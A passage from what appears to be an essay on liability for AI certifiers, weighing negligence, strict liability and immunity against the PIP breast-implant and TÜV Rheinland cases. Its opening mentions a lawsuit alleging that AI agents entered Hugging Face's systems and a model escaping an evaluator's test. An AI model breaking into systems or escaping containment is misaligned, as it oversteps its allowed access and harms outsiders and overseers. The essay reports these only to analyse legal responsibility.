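Knowledge is harder to prove. LASST alleges that the agents "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's systems, and that OpenAI's staff caused this knowingly or through wilful blindness. California's new law stops OpenAI from arguing that the AI acted alone, but LASST would still have to prove its claim about what the staff knew. A negligence claim would avoid this difficulty, because Hugging Face would only need to show that OpenAI did not adequately contain a foreseeable danger.

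The same reasoning could make a verifier the defendant. Outside evaluators also ask for models without safeguards, and a model that escaped from an evaluator's test could harm the same kinds of strangers. An evaluator should agree with the developer in advance on who is responsible for containing the model and whose insurance would pay. That agreement would divide the loss between them, but the victim could still sue both.

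### Careful verifiers or fewer verifiers

Whether liability makes a certifier careful depends on how likely victims are to win and how much the certifier can pay. Suppose a thorough audit costs $10,000 more than a superficial one, and cuts the chance of approving a dangerous agent from 5% to 1%. Each dangerous agent does $1 million of damage:

| Situation | Expected saving from the thorough audit | Is it worth $10,000 to the certifier? |
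|---|---|---|
| Every victim wins, and the certifier can pay | $40,000 | Yes |
| Victims recover a tenth of the damage | $4,000 | No |
| Every victim wins, but the certifier has only $200,000 | $8,000 | No |

A small certifier can go bankrupt instead of paying, so larger claims do not make it more careful. Compulsory insurance would help if the insurer checked the certifier's work. European rules already required notified bodies to carry liability insurance when TÜV Rheinland was approving PIP's breast implants, but this requirement evidently did not prevent the failure.

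The opposite fear is that one mistake could destroy a certifier. The German insurer claimed about €1,934 per woman. If each of the 13,456 women in the Aix case received that much, the total would be about €26 million. At the €40,000 Schmitt wanted, it would be about €538 million. These totals are hypothetical, but either would bankrupt most AI testing firms. The remaining certifiers would probably be large accounting and inspection companies, which may know less about AI than the small research groups they replaced. The proposed federal immunity for licensed verifiers is a response to this fear.

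After PIP, a 2017 EU regulation made surprise audits of medical device makers compulsory and set stricter conditions for notified bodies. Fewer organisations qualified, and in 2023 the EU extended its deadlines partly because those that remained could not handle the work. The shortage shows that a market for verification can shrink when the demands on verifiers rise quickly. It is only indirect evidence on whether lawsuits drive verifiers away, because it was caused by stricter approval.

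Lawsuits are also slow. French courts were still considering TÜV Rheinland's liability ten years after the first judgment against it, whereas the Gujarat experiment made auditors more accurate within two years by changing how they were paid and re-checking their work. An AI certifier's managers may have left long before a court rules.

If certifiers must act only on warning signs, they have a reason to look at fewer records. The French ruling weakens that incentive, because the court held the auditors responsible for a mismatch they should have noticed. But the court relied partly on the fact that they had checked the purchasing department, and an auditor who had never checked it might have had a better defence. A written minimum set of checks, such as comparing the vendor's model bills with its number of requests, would keep certifiers from gaining that advantage by checking less.

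Making certifiers liable for carelessness, with a minimum list of checks and compulsory insurance, therefore seems better than immunity or strict liability. Under strict liability, a certifier would have to pay whenever an agent it approved gave even one dangerous answer, which no amount of testing can rule out. A certifier liable only for carelessness can protect itself by doing its checks properly. One such check, comparing a year of model bills with the agent's logs, might take an afternoon.
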